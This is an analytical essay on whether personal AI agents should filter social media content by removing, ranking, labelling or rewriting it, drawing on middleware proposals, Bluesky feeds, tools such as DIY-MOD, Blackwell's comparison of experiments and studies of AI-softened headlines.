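# Should personal AI agents filter what users see by removing content or by rewriting it?

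## Personal agents and the proposal to let users choose their own filters

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one user. Some agents shop or book travel. Others filter what the user sees in a feed, an inbox or a web page. They follow standing rules, usually the user's own, about what to filter and how.

Suppose a neighbour posts this in a local group: "The council is closing Mill Road to cars from Monday, and the idiots who voted for it should be ashamed." One member of the group drives down Mill Road every morning and has told her agent that she is tired of insults. The agent could handle the post in four ways. Removal hides the whole post from her but leaves it online for everyone else. Ranking changes the post's place in her feed, in this case moving it near the bottom, without changing the post itself. Labelling adds a note such as "contains insults" to the unaltered post. Rewriting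 shows her altered words, images or sound in place of the original, so she might read: "The council is closing Mill Road to cars from Monday, and I think the people who voted for it were wrong."

The word "filtering" covers all four. In this case, removal would keep her from seeing the news about the road, while the rewrite would give her the news in a sentence the neighbour never wrote.

### The middleware proposal

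The idea that users should choose their own filters is older than personal AI agents. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed giving some of the filtering to "middleware", third-party software between a platform and its users that selects, orders or labels content for them. Fukuyama's *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021) argues that the largest platforms can amplify or silence voices on a scale that changes political outcomes, and that the usual remedies of breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users carry their data elsewhere and privacy law are all inadequate. His reply to critics, *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), gives some of the reasons. It argues that a break-up would probably fail because network economies draw people to where others already are, that Americans were too polarised to agree on content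 rules, and that a privacy law might entrench the companies that already held the data.

Under the proposal, platforms would give up their sole control over how political content reaches people. They would probably lose some advertising revenue too, since the group thought regulators would have to make them share it with the middleware firms. It was less settled how much of the product they would lose. In the heavy version, middleware replaces the entire interface and presents the platform's data in a completely different way. In the light version, it only adds something like a credibility score beside a news link. By mid-2021 Fukuyama had concluded that only the light version was politically feasible. He also thought platforms should keep filtering out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement themselves, because that work is expensive and they can afford it.

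The proposal would let users choose who edits what they see. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), which explains the idea to general readers, gives the example of a product search that favours eco-friendly or American-made goods. It also cites a working example, NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that at the time rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

The middleware proposal aimed to shrink the platforms' power, and making anyone's feed more pleasant was at most a side effect. Fukuyama said explicitly that public policy could not aim to eliminate toxic content, and some of his critics thought middleware would spread more of it. The woman with the Mill Road problem wants something more modest. She could use the same tools, but an argument about Facebook's power doesn't help decide what her agent should do with a rude post.

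Fukuyama asked a narrower version of that question: should middleware be able to block content, or only label it? He did not include rewriting as an option. He had come to worry about takedowns because users rarely notice that a post is missing, but he left the question open.

### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller's essay in the same exchange, also titled *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), supported the proposal and listed four problems that would have to be solved before it could work. Keller, a lawyer at Stanford who had earlier worked for Google, spent most of the essay on the two problems closest to her own field.

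One of the other two was remote processing, because a newcomer would have to handle enormous quantities of platform data from outside and still match the platform's own service. Keller left this to the engineers and called herself a cautious optimist, partly because Twitter was then working on a model for it. The other was payment. She argued that without a profit motive, few or no middleware providers would appear, so the distribution of advertising money would have to change in some way.

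Keller was more worried about the cost of curation. Facebook employed tens of thousands of people to moderate content in dozens of languages, and no small provider could do the same. Her partial solution was for providers to share the factual groundwork. When a risqué Brazilian pop song goes viral, one translation of the lyrics should be enough for all of them, and each can then decide for itself whether to rank, remove or label the song. But nobody had built the shared database. The line between information and judgment is also unclear, so a common reference work might spread the big platforms' assessments to everyone, which would defeat the purpose. Keller also cited the Internet Content Rating Association, which planned in the early 2000s to let people subscribe to filters from organisations they trusted, such as a block-list from their church. No organisations came forward to make the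 filters, because the work was hard and thankless and the scheme gave them no way to earn money from it.

Middleware also raises a privacy problem for users' friends. A user can give a middleware company permission to read her own data, but her feed consists largely of other people's. Keller imagined a cousin who shares breastfeeding pictures with a short list of friends on Facebook. Fukuyama said the middleware company should not see them. That protects the cousin but severely limits the service, since Keller estimated that middleware on Facebook could miss content from over 80 percent of users. Allowing access would mean handing friends' data to an outside developer, which is what happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Keller did not claim to have a solution and hadn't seen a convincing technical one.

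### What happened on Bluesky

By 2024 some platforms had opened up enough for people to try the idea. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, a report whose contributors include Fukuyama and Keller, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) defined middleware more strictly. It comes from third parties and is open, meaning that outsiders can plug it in without undue restrictions. It is also composable, meaning that users can combine several providers. Users choose the provider and keep control of their experience. Hogg and colleagues call such services "delegated user agents" and suggest that much of their discussion may soon apply to AI agents. They also concede that middleware on the big centralised platforms depends on the platform's cooperation, and that X, formerly Twitter, had become less open.

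Bluesky, a microblogging network with more than 45 million users, did cooperate. Since 2023 it has let anyone publish a "custom feed", a rule for selecting and ordering posts, for other people to subscribe to. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who run such feeds and two developers of feed-building tools, and gathered data on 88,302 feeds. They consider Bluesky's custom feeds the first large-scale case of middleware for feed recommendation, which makes them the best available test of Keller's worries.

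Most of the feeds have very few subscribers. Bluesky's protocol does not show who reads a feed, so the researchers counted the people who had "liked" a feed as its subscribers. About 49,000 feeds had at least one subscriber. The median among those feeds was three subscribers, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

Simple feeds were easy to build, but anything more complex was hard. Of the 24 creators, 21 used a third-party tool or had moved to one, and most of their feeds included any post that contained a chosen word or hashtag. The tools use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, to find these matches, and some creators admitted that they didn't really understand the ones they had written and avoided changing them. Only three had the skill to build their own infrastructure, and even they were competing with Bluesky's Discover feed, which draws on detailed records of what people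 click and view. Bluesky has recently begun to release some of that data to feed developers.

Running a feed is mostly unpaid work. The developer of one tool that hosts thousands of feeds had about 150 sponsors, who had covered most of the server bill, and one $1,000 grant from Bluesky. Then traffic grew around the US elections, and donations no longer covered the cost. One of the largest news feeds carries advertisements, which its creator estimates brought in $2,000 to $3,000 over a year. About half of that went to other development projects.

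An open network with public posts does much to solve the problems of remote processing and friends' privacy, but much less to solve those of payment and the cost of curation. Zhou and colleagues also found a weakness that Keller had not listed. A creator can change what a feed does without telling anyone. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of subscribers still had it pinned.

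### What language models add

In 2021 Fukuyama wrote that nobody knew whether AI would let small providers filter the mass of platform content. It now does, at least for one user's feed. A language model can judge a post against an instruction in ordinary words, without a keyword list or a staff of moderators. It can also translate Keller's Brazilian song immediately. Basic comprehension has become far cheaper, though fast-moving slang and coded symbols are presumably harder.

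Bouncer, from the AI company Imbue, is a removal tool that anyone can install on Chrome, Firefox or an iPhone. The user types what she doesn't want to see on X, and the tool hides matching posts. The description can be as loose as "arrogance" or "pessimism", which no keyword filter could handle (Philipose, *Bouncer*, 2026). Bluesky has its own plain-language tool, Attie. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* describes how users can request, for example, electronic music and experimental sound and get a custom feed without coding. 24matins' *Attie* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Bluesky had extended Attie to make small websites, games and quizzes.

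Both tools select content. A language model can also change it, which is the larger break with middleware as Fukuyama described it. *reTone*, an extension in the Chrome Web Store, adds a rewrite button to posts on Reddit and LinkedIn. One click produces a short summary, a version without corporate jargon, or a joke version in internet slang. Because the user has to click on each post, she always knows she is reading a rewrite. Researchers have gone further with DIY-MOD, a browser extension that transforms posts to suit each user's stated sensitivities.

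Other examples are experiments. *This AI Browser Is Building the Front End for the Dead Internet* (Dellinger, 2026) covers Gem Browser, a test app from a Google DeepMind engineer that uses a Gemini model to restyle any web page, for example as a comic book. Dellinger disliked it, partly because nothing guarantees that the model won't add invented text to a news story. *Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes The Politer, a tool that takes a whole social media thread, removes the insults, constructs the best version of each underlying argument and writes a neutral report. Chua, a journalist, built it over a lunchtime and doesn't present it as a real product, but that it could be built so quickly is probably more important.

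Some users are starting to filter their feeds themselves. *How I Fixed My LinkedIn Feed* (Brodzinski, 2026) recounts three failed attempts to train LinkedIn's algorithm by clicking "hide this post" and similar buttons. Brodzinski then built a replacement feed with help from an AI coding tool. *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* (Egbon, 2026) found in November that some platforms have tools for screening out low-grade AI content, while others require much more effort from users. Agents may not need a platform's permission to filter it. *Scraping our friends back* (jared, 2026) argues that platforms will struggle to stop agents that read a page inside the user's own browser and rebuild it there. That may be optimistic, since Meta has worked hard to defeat ad blockers, and Keller recalled that a Facebook lawsuit put an end to Power Ventures, a company that merged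 several social feeds into one interface.

Working inside the browser changes how much each item on Keller's list matters. Remote processing matters much less, because the agent handles one person's feed and the platform has already delivered it. This also means the agent can only work with what the platform chose to send, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Payment is less pressing when people can build a filter for themselves. Friends' privacy is, if anything, a bigger concern, because an agent that reads whatever the user can read will also read the cousin's pictures. If the model runs on a company's servers, the pictures may go there too. In 2026 Imbue was serving Bouncer's model from its own data centre and was working on a version for laptops and phones. reTone already runs on the user's computer, with a much smaller model. The trade-off between usefulness and privacy also applies to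 agents that do much more than filter feeds. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, reported in December that people who want the most from their agents have to give up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on user data.

In 2021, software could hide the post about Mill Road, move it or label it, and the dispute was over who should control the software. Now the woman can have her own agent, which can also rewrite the post to make it more polite. The open question is still when the agent should remove a post and when it should rewrite one.

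## How removing, ranking, labelling and rewriting differ

A feed can be treated as an ordered list of items, each carrying its author's name, and each of the four operations changes the list the user sees. Removal shortens the list and ranking reorders it. Labelling and rewriting leave every item in its place, and a rewritten item still carries its original author's name.

Removing, ranking, labelling and rewriting differ in whether users can work out the original content from what they see, and whether they could mistake what they see for original content if nothing marks the change.

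| Operation | Can she recover the original from the display? | Could she mistake an unmarked display for an original? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Yes, by ignoring the note | Only if she takes the note for the author's own words |
| Ranking | Every item, but not always the order | The order, yes; the items are all genuine |
| Removal | Only the items that remain | The feed as a whole, yes; each remaining item is genuine |
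| Rewriting | Usually not | Yes, item by item |

Labelling is the simplest case, provided the user can tell the agent's note from the post. Ranking keeps every post in principle, but one that the agent has moved to position 400 is effectively removed. If the original order was chronological, the user can restore it from the timestamps, but if the platform's algorithm chose the order, nothing on the screen records it.

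Silent removal leaves no visible gap. The woman who drives down Mill Road would see a feed that could easily be an unfiltered one from a day when her neighbour posted nothing, but everything she read would still be something that somebody wrote. A silent rewrite removes that guarantee. She couldn't tell that "I think the people who voted for it were wrong" was a rewrite, because her neighbour could have written it. She also couldn't work out what her neighbour originally wrote, because a mild grumble and a long tirade might both be rewritten as that sentence.

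Users can sometimes tell from the rest of the feed that something has been removed. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* (2021), which deals with gaps in displays of data, distinguishes missing data that a user can observe directly from missing data that she can only infer from what is left. If she sees the reply "No need to call anyone an idiot" but not the post it answers, she can guess what was removed. She can't easily check the guess, though, and an agent that also filtered replies would remove the clue.

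A tool can also store the original and offer it on request, as DIY-MOD does. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes how DIY-MOD puts a badge on every post it has modified and lets users click through its warnings to the unaltered post. This is a different kind of recoverability because the original is in the tool rather than the display, and users need a reason to click. A button for undoing an edit also shows users that the post was edited.

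### Hard cases

Suppose the neighbour had written, "The council is not closing Mill Road to cars from Monday." An agent that deletes the word "not" adds no text, but it makes her appear to say the opposite. Removal therefore has to mean removing whole items. An author puts her name to the whole item, and a cut inside it leaves her name on a statement she didn't make. Any such cut counts as rewriting, even if it is harmless.

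The rule can fail. If the neighbour posts "I hear they're closing Mill Road on Monday" and, a minute later, "Ignore that, the idiots at the paper got it wrong," an agent that filters out insults will remove the second post, a whole item, and the woman will take a pointless detour on Monday. The sensible fix is probably to treat a run of posts by one author as a single item. Replies from other people are harder, because removing a post can leave "Exactly right" under one that the replier never meant to endorse.

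Blurring a word changes the inside of an item, so by the same rule it is a rewrite. But readers can see the edit and won't mistake it for the author's own text. DIY-MOD can blur single words or phrases, and it can also hide an entire block of text behind a warning. Hiding text this way is better called a marked, reversible removal than a label, because the user can't read the post until she clicks.

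The difference between a visible gap and an invisible one is clearer in photographs. DIY-MOD can hide a needle by covering it with an opaque rectangle or by inpainting, which deletes the needle and invents a background in its place. Both methods discard the same part of the picture, but the user knows something was there when she sees the rectangle, whereas inpainting gives her what Rashed and Jahanbakhsh call "a new, plausible reality where the object never existed". Inpainting is rewriting, although people would naturally describe it as removing the needle.

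Rashed and Jahanbakhsh judge their edits on three scales. Semantic fidelity is how far the edit keeps the original's intended meaning, trigger fidelity is how close the distressing element stays to its original form, and perceptual smoothness is how natural the result looks. The rectangle does badly on smoothness and inpainting does well. Smoother edits make the feed more pleasant but are harder to notice, so they have the greatest need for a visible mark showing that the content was changed.

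Even a smooth edit can leave clues to what it removed. One study participant saw a vaccine infographic in which the software had painted the needle out of a picture of a baby's injection, and inferred from the position of the hand and arm that there had probably been a syringe. But the researchers had told everyone in the comparison that the system had altered all the posts, and someone without that warning would have less reason to look so closely.

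A summary is a label if it appears above the full article and a rewrite if it replaces the article. Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications fall somewhere between the two. In December 2024, one of them condensed several BBC News alerts into a line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the killing of a healthcare executive, had not shot himself. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains that the summary sits at the top of a stack of notifications from the same app, so the originals were still underneath. But the summary was a rewrite because the reader saw it first and, according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024), the false story carried the BBC's name.

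Apple responded by promising a software change that would make it clearer when a notification was a summary, according to a BBC report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025). A clearer label helps the BBC more than the reader, who would know that software wrote the headline but not that the headline was false.

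Translation is also a rewrite, since it changes every word, though the user has usually asked for it. A user who could check the translation against the original probably wouldn't need it. An unlabelled translation can mislead her even when it is accurate, because she may think that a Brazilian author chose the English wording and blame him for clumsiness that the software introduced.

### The angry colleague

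This example uses invented numbers to show what a mark adds. A colleague has a 10 percent chance of being angry on any given day. He writes harshly 80 percent of the time when he is angry and 10 percent of the time when he is calm. The woman wants to tell from his message whether he is angry.

If he writes 1,000 messages, 100 when angry and 900 when calm, and 80 of the angry messages and 90 of the calm ones are harsh, then he wrote 80 of the 170 harsh messages when angry. Reading a harsh message in its original wording should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that he is angry from 10 percent to 47 percent. He wrote 20 of the 830 mild messages when angry, so a mild message should lower her estimate from 10 percent to 2.4 percent.

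Now suppose her agent silently makes every harsh message mild, so all 1,000 arrive in the same tone. If she knows what the agent does, she learns nothing from the tone, and her estimate of the chance of anger stays at 10 percent. If she doesn't know, she takes each message at face value and estimates 2.4 percent. For a message that was originally harsh, the correct estimate is 47 percent, about twenty times hers.

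Suppose instead that the agent softens the message and adds the mark "harsh wording changed". The mark appears on the same 170 messages, 80 of them angry, so her estimate is again 47 percent. It would also be 47 percent if the agent removed the message and left the line "message removed for harshness". A marked rewrite and a marked removal are equally informative about his anger, and a silent rewrite is far less informative. So a user who has chosen between removal and rewriting still has to decide whether the agent should mark what it does.

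The wording of the mark also matters. DIY-MOD's badge reads "Modified by DIY-MOD", which is enough for someone with a single filter. But suppose the colleague's messages pass through an agent that also shortens one mild message in five and puts the same "edited" badge on every message it changes. The badge appears on 336 messages, of which 84 were originally angry, so her estimate that a badged message was angry rises only to 25 percent.

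Software can't mark a change that it hasn't detected, and language models may soften text without being asked. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined text that passed through chains of AI models. Disgust almost vanished from the text, and the variation in how certain it sounded fell by 98.5 percent. The paper notes that a single pass may do little damage, so these results are weaker evidence about one agent reading one inbox. They are more worrying when the colleague's software has polished the message before the woman's agent summarises it.

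### Blackwell's comparison of signals

The general theory behind the example goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which examines when one source of evidence is more informative than another. An "experiment" here is a set of probability distributions over what an observer might see, one for each possible state of the world. In the example, the states are "angry" and "calm", and the observer sees a harsh or a mild message. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, any expected result achievable with B is also achievable with A.

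Checking that one decision at a time would be hopeless. Blackwell linked it to a simpler test, which is whether someone who has the first signal can imitate the second by processing the first further, perhaps with added randomness, without looking at the world again. If they can, the second signal is a "garbling" of the first, and the first is at least as informative. In 1951 he proved the converse only for cases with two states, which include the colleague example. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof that removed the limit on outcomes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result in terms of preferences: every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her prior beliefs and whatever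 she stands to lose, likes the ungarbled signal at least as much as the garbled one.

Silent softening garbles tone about as completely as possible because it turns both "harsh" and "mild" into "mild", so an angry man and a calm one always produce the same output. No later processing of the tone can undo this because, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* puts it, "a garbling cannot restore what it discards." A specific mark avoids the loss because it turns "harsh" and "mild" into two different outputs, which the reader can translate back.

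Suppose a friendly phone call takes the woman two minutes and, if her colleague is angry, saves her forty minutes of trouble later. The call is worth making whenever the chance of anger is above 5 percent. If she sees the messages as sent, she calls after each of the 170 harsh ones and saves a net 2,860 minutes over the 1,000 messages. If the agent silently softens the harsh ones and she knows it does this, she puts the chance of anger at 10 percent for every message, calls every time and saves only 2,000 minutes. If she doesn't know, she puts the chance at 2.4 percent, never calls and saves nothing.

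She would have done better with no messages at all, because she would have stayed at 10 percent, called every day and saved the 2,000 minutes. A reader who doesn't know that messages are being softened can therefore end up worse off than one who receives none. Blackwell's theorem compares people who know how their signals are produced, and a useless signal does them no harm.

The theorem also ignores how unpleasant a message is to read. The woman presumably uses a filter because harsh messages upset her. Blackwell's result establishes only that she gives up some information, which she could reasonably accept to avoid being upset.

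A mark restores only one fact about the original message. Of the 170 harsh messages, say 135 are merely curt, 50 of them from an angry man, and 35 are abusive, 30 of them from an angry man. If she read the original, she would put the chance that he was angry at 37 percent for a curt message and 86 percent for an abusive one. With only the mark "harsh wording changed", she would put it at 47 percent for both. She also can't tell whether he was angry with her or with the printer, or whether he threatened to go to her manager. More detailed marks would help, but a mark that included every detail would amount to the original message.

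Marked removal and a good rewrite tell the user the same amount about the colleague's anger, but the rewrite preserves more of nearly everything else he said. If he also wrote that the figures are due at noon, a good rewrite passes that on, while a notice of removal doesn't.

### What silence conveys

Silent removal leaves the woman with no message to interpret, but she can still learn something from its absence. Economists have studied the same inference about people who choose what to disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the classic results. Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that if disclosure costs nothing and everyone knows the sender has information, sceptical receivers assume that silence hides bad news, so every sender except the one with the worst news discloses it. Dye found in 1985 that this result fails when the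 sender might have had nothing to disclose, because receivers can't tell concealment from ignorance.

The woman's agent isn't a strategic sender, but she faces the same puzzle. Suppose her colleague writes every Friday, and she knows that her agent silently removes harsh messages. An empty inbox on a Friday then means he sent a harsh message, so she can infer a 47 percent chance that he is angry even though the agent leaves no mark. Now suppose he writes on only half of Fridays, whatever his mood. Over 1,000 Fridays, he writes nothing on 500 and is angry on 50 of those. The agent removes a harsh message on another 85, and he is angry on 40 of those. An empty inbox now implies only a 15 percent chance that he is angry. Most feeds are more like the second case, since nobody knows how often to expect a neighbour to post.

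If she doesn't know that her agent removes anything, she assumes he didn't write and still puts the chance that he is angry at 10 percent. Silently removing a single harsh message therefore leaves her uninformed, whereas silently rewriting it falsely reassures her. This advantage of removal shrinks as messages add up, because both methods come to mislead her badly. Suppose his mood doesn't change during a bad week, and he sends four harsh messages and one mild one. If she saw the originals and treated each as separate evidence, she would be 99 percent sure that he is angry. With silent removal, she sees only the mild message and puts the chance at 2.4 percent. With silent rewriting, she sees five mild messages and puts it below one in ten thousand.

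All of these figures depend on the reader drawing the right conclusions from what she can't see, and many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold information. Senders tended to withhold bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

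Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, made the inference much easier and still found the same problem. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three, and it hid the rest. Enke explained this rule to participants and tested them on it before they could start.

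Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so their expected average is 70, and the best estimate is 110. Someone who ignores them and averages the visible numbers answers 130. For 60 percent of participants, the typical response was either the correct Bayesian one or one that ignored the hidden numbers completely. A control group that saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number did better, although it had no more information.

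The woman who knows that her agent softens harsh messages is in a similar position to Enke's participants. She agreed to the rule, perhaps months ago, and to stay at 10 percent she has to remember it each time a pleasant message arrives. The comparison is only suggestive, because Enke hid numbers rather than softening emails. If anything, her task is harder, since hiding a number at least leaves fewer numbers on the screen. Enke also added a short reminder on the answer screen to think about the numbers participants couldn't see, which cut the neglect by about half.

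## The argument for rewriting

By Blackwell's theorem, a rewrite can never tell an ideal reader more than the original would. The argument for rewriting is about real readers, who may want what a post contains and still be unable to face it as it stands. It has four premises:

1. Valuable and distressing elements often share one item.
2. Removing the item loses both.
3. A rewrite can take out the distressing element and leave the valuable one.
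4. Readers will then engage with things they would otherwise avoid.

The Mill Road post suits the argument well because the news about the road and the insult are in separate halves of the sentence. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD for harder cases, and their paper is probably the fullest defence of rewriting so far.

### Posts that people both want and dread

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 people about ordinary content that upset them. One man recovering from a binge-eating disorder wanted to see who was in the restaurant photographs his friends kept posting, but couldn't tolerate seeing the food. A woman with a phobia of jewellery wanted to join discussions of the phobia, but a filter on its name would hide those discussions along with the pictures that triggered it. A veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder said that when people he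 valued posted upsetting things, he would "miss out on everything else they have to say".

The interviews show that posts of this kind exist, but they can't show how common such posts are, because the researchers recruited partly through forums about phobias and trauma and chose people who could recall a recent example.

The paper opens with a woman who had a miscarriage and then saw a friend's pregnancy announcement. She could unfollow the friend or put up with more posts like it. This example doesn't fit the argument for rewriting very well. In the restaurant photograph, the food is separate from the friends, but in the announcement, the news that hurts her is also the news she would want about her friend. An agent could remove the exclamation marks and blur any ultrasound picture, and she would still learn that her friend was pregnant.

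Removal loses both elements, but the loss may be small. The woman who drives down Mill Road might learn about the closure from a road sign. Some interviewees had already given up far more than single posts. One had stopped visiting support forums, and the woman who had miscarried stayed offline for a time because she was afraid of what she might see. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh present rewriting as a third option for people who otherwise have to choose between harm and disconnection. But a filter that reliably hid the right posts might also have brought these two back online. Part of the benefit comes from detecting the right posts, whether the tool then hides or rewrites them.

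### What a rewrite has to achieve

Algebra makes the idea of "separating" value from distress more exact. Suppose reading an item gives a user value *v* and distress *d*, for a net benefit of *v* − *d*. Removing the item gives her a net benefit of zero, and a rewrite that keeps a share *s* of the value and a share *t* of the distress gives her *sv* − *td*. The rewrite is better than removal when *v*/*d* is greater than *t*/*s*, and better than the original when *v*/*d* is less than (1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*).

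Rewriting a post helps only if it removes a larger share of the distress than of the value. Suppose a rewrite keeps 90 percent of the value and leaves 30 percent of the distress. Rewriting is then better than showing the post unchanged or removing it whenever the post's value is between a third of its distress and seven times its distress, which is a wide range. If the rewrite instead halves both, it is never the best option, because she would be better off seeing the whole post if its value exceeds its distress and seeing nothing if the distress is greater. The restaurant photograph probably meets the condition for rewriting, and the pregnancy announcement probably doesn't.

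### How DIY-MOD chooses an edit

A DIY-MOD user describes in a chat window what upsets her. If the description is vague, the tool asks, for example, whether she means all jewellery or only some kinds. She also specifies how strongly she reacts, whether the filter covers text, images or both, and whether it lasts a day, a week or indefinitely.

When she opens Reddit, the extension intercepts each batch of about 25 posts before the browser displays it and sends the text and images to a server. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compares each post with her filters. Posts that match no filter pass through unchanged. For those that match, GPT-4o uses descriptions of all the available edits to predict which ones would suit her and the post. Besides the blurs, warnings, rectangles and inpainting described earlier, the tool can rewrite a passage of text. It can also shrink the upsetting object in a picture,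 replace it with something harmless (a leaf for a spider, for example), or redraw it as a painting. The tool usually produces three candidate images, which GPT-4o scores against the original.

No edit does best on all three scales described earlier: fidelity to the meaning, fidelity to the trigger and smoothness. For instance, shrinking the food in a restaurant photograph is truer to the scene than painting it out, so it leaves more of the trigger in view.

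To weigh these trade-offs, the scorer rates how seamless each edit is, how well it keeps the facts without inventing any, and how safe this user would feel, given her filter and what she wrote in the chat. It then subtracts a fourth mark for trivialising a serious subject, such as by redrawing a war photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, and the edit with the highest total is chosen.

All this takes time and money. If every post in a batch has both text and a picture that match a filter, the tool needs about 250 model calls. The first batch takes 5 to 15 seconds to appear, and edited images arrive later. The tool then requests each new batch when the user is about 40 percent of the way through the current one, so someone scrolling at a normal pace doesn't notice a delay. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh consider the cost of the model calls a constraint on running the tool at scale. But they used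 models that are now old: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for scoring and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for image editing. Current models would presumably do the same work better and more cheaply.

### What happened when people used it

Fifteen people then browsed their own Reddit feeds with DIY-MOD for about an hour each, sharing their screens and describing their reactions aloud. Some filtered content about phobias and traumatic subjects, while others filtered spoilers for a television series, talk of student loans, or clickbait about child influencers.

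They liked being in control, and one said "the ball now is in my court." Some worried about building their own bubble. One welcomed the tool's occasional failures, saying that complete control would be psychologically unhealthy.

All the participants considered the "Modified by DIY-MOD" badge essential because it let them tell edited posts from unedited ones. When the tool couldn't produce an edit, it showed the original post with the badge still on it, and participants treated the badge as a cue to look away.

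For people with text filters, the tool also frequently covered the post with a warning instead of rewriting it. If a whole post is about the sensitive subject, a rewrite can't remove the subject and keep the meaning, and blurring would leave nothing to read. For these posts, *s* and *t* are about equal, and newer models won't help much because the difficulty comes from the post itself.

Some participants saw no posts that matched their filters in an hour of ordinary browsing, and some of them went looking for such posts in parts of Reddit where they expected to find them. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh therefore ran a second, more controlled study with 12 of the 15 participants. They built each person a feed of 10 to 15 posts related to that person's filters and showed two edited versions of every post side by side. One was the edit DIY-MOD ranked first, and the other was chosen at random from those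 it ranked second to fifth.

Participants preferred the scorer's first choice 63 percent of the time for images and 79.1 percent of the time for text. Guessing would have produced 50 percent, so the scorer had learned something about what people wanted, at least for text. These figures don't show that people prefer rewriting to hiding, because both versions were always edits, and the edits included warnings that covered the whole text. In the paper's illustration of the study, the participant chose a full overlay for the text and a covered-up region for the image.

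People's reasons are more informative than the percentages. One participant wanted a random photograph of animal cruelty covered completely. When a similar photograph accompanied news about a case she had been following, she preferred it redrawn as an impressionist painting so she could keep up with the story. Another participant, who found crime images very distressing, immediately chose to cover them completely and said, "I'm not seeing any part of this."

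Visible gaps often made people curious. One participant said blurred text "makes me want to know more". Another, who knew that the tool had edited every post, felt that a seamless removal was hiding something. The edits that worked let people stop thinking about the subject. Sometimes this required a complete, harmless picture, but a short note explaining why an image was hidden was sometimes enough. This complicates the case for marking edits, because a mark that keeps users informed can also tempt them to look at what they asked not to see. A note that gives a reason is probably a better mark than a blur.

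Rashed and Jahanbakhsh also audited the edits, checking five text posts and five images for each of the 15 participants. All 75 text posts had changed as intended. Of the 75 images, nine were unchanged or edited in the wrong place, and four were edited although they didn't match the user's filter. The other 62, or 83 percent, were correct. The audit covered only posts that carried the badge, so it couldn't measure how many upsetting posts the tool had missed. For text, it confirmed only that the edits had been made, and they could still have changed the posts' meaning.

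### Softer words and different claims

The premise most open to doubt is that rewriting can remove the distress from a text and leave the rest intact. Some of the best evidence comes from partisan news. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether conservatives would trust liberal headlines more once an AI model had toned them down. They took 20 headlines with one-line descriptions from the opinion pages of MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and kept the ten that a pilot group of conservatives trusted least.

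The first experiment limited OpenAI's o3-mini to replacing emotive words with milder ones. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", the model changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". Each of 176 Republicans read all ten headlines, some original and some softened, and rated them on seven-point scales.

Average trust differed by 0.05 of a point between readers of the softened and original headlines, which is well within chance, and readers of the softened ones were no more willing to consider the columnist's view. They also didn't find the headlines significantly less biased. A separate group saw both versions side by side, which people reading a filtered feed can't do, and rated the softened headlines slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the originals.

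In the second experiment, the model could rewrite whole sentences to make them less emotional and suit "a conservative communication style". The headline about the Civil Rights Act now described an action "viewed as permitting discrimination", and its description gave the government's stated aim of simplifying hiring rules before the change's possible effects. This time, trust rose by 0.37 of a point among 176 conservatives, who also found the headlines less biased and somewhat more complete. Across those conservatives and 172 liberals, willingness to consider the view rose by 0.19. Feroz and Kunst had wondered whether liberals would resent the watered-down versions, but liberals also trusted them slightly more.

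Of the two edits, only the one that altered the columnist's argument had an effect. The columnist had asserted that the order licenses discrimination, but the rewrite reports only that somebody takes that view, which would be true even if the columnist were wrong. Feroz and Kunst had forbidden the model to add or remove facts in either experiment. Other conservatives who compared the versions still judged that a factual claim had changed 24 percent of the time for the word swaps and 38.1 percent of the time for the reframed headlines.

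Feroz and Kunst argue that these changes didn't drive the result, because it held when they controlled for how similar in meaning raters found the two versions of each headline. This control does little to support their argument, because every headline appeared in both versions, and a similarity score shared by both could hardly explain a difference between them. Testing whether the gains were larger for the headlines that had changed most would be more informative.

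The same choice comes up on Mill Road. An agent could change "the idiots who voted for it should be ashamed" to "the foolish people who voted for it should be ashamed", which is faithful but barely an improvement. Or it could write "Some residents are unhappy with how the council voted", which is much calmer but replaces the neighbour's own verdict with a report about unnamed residents.

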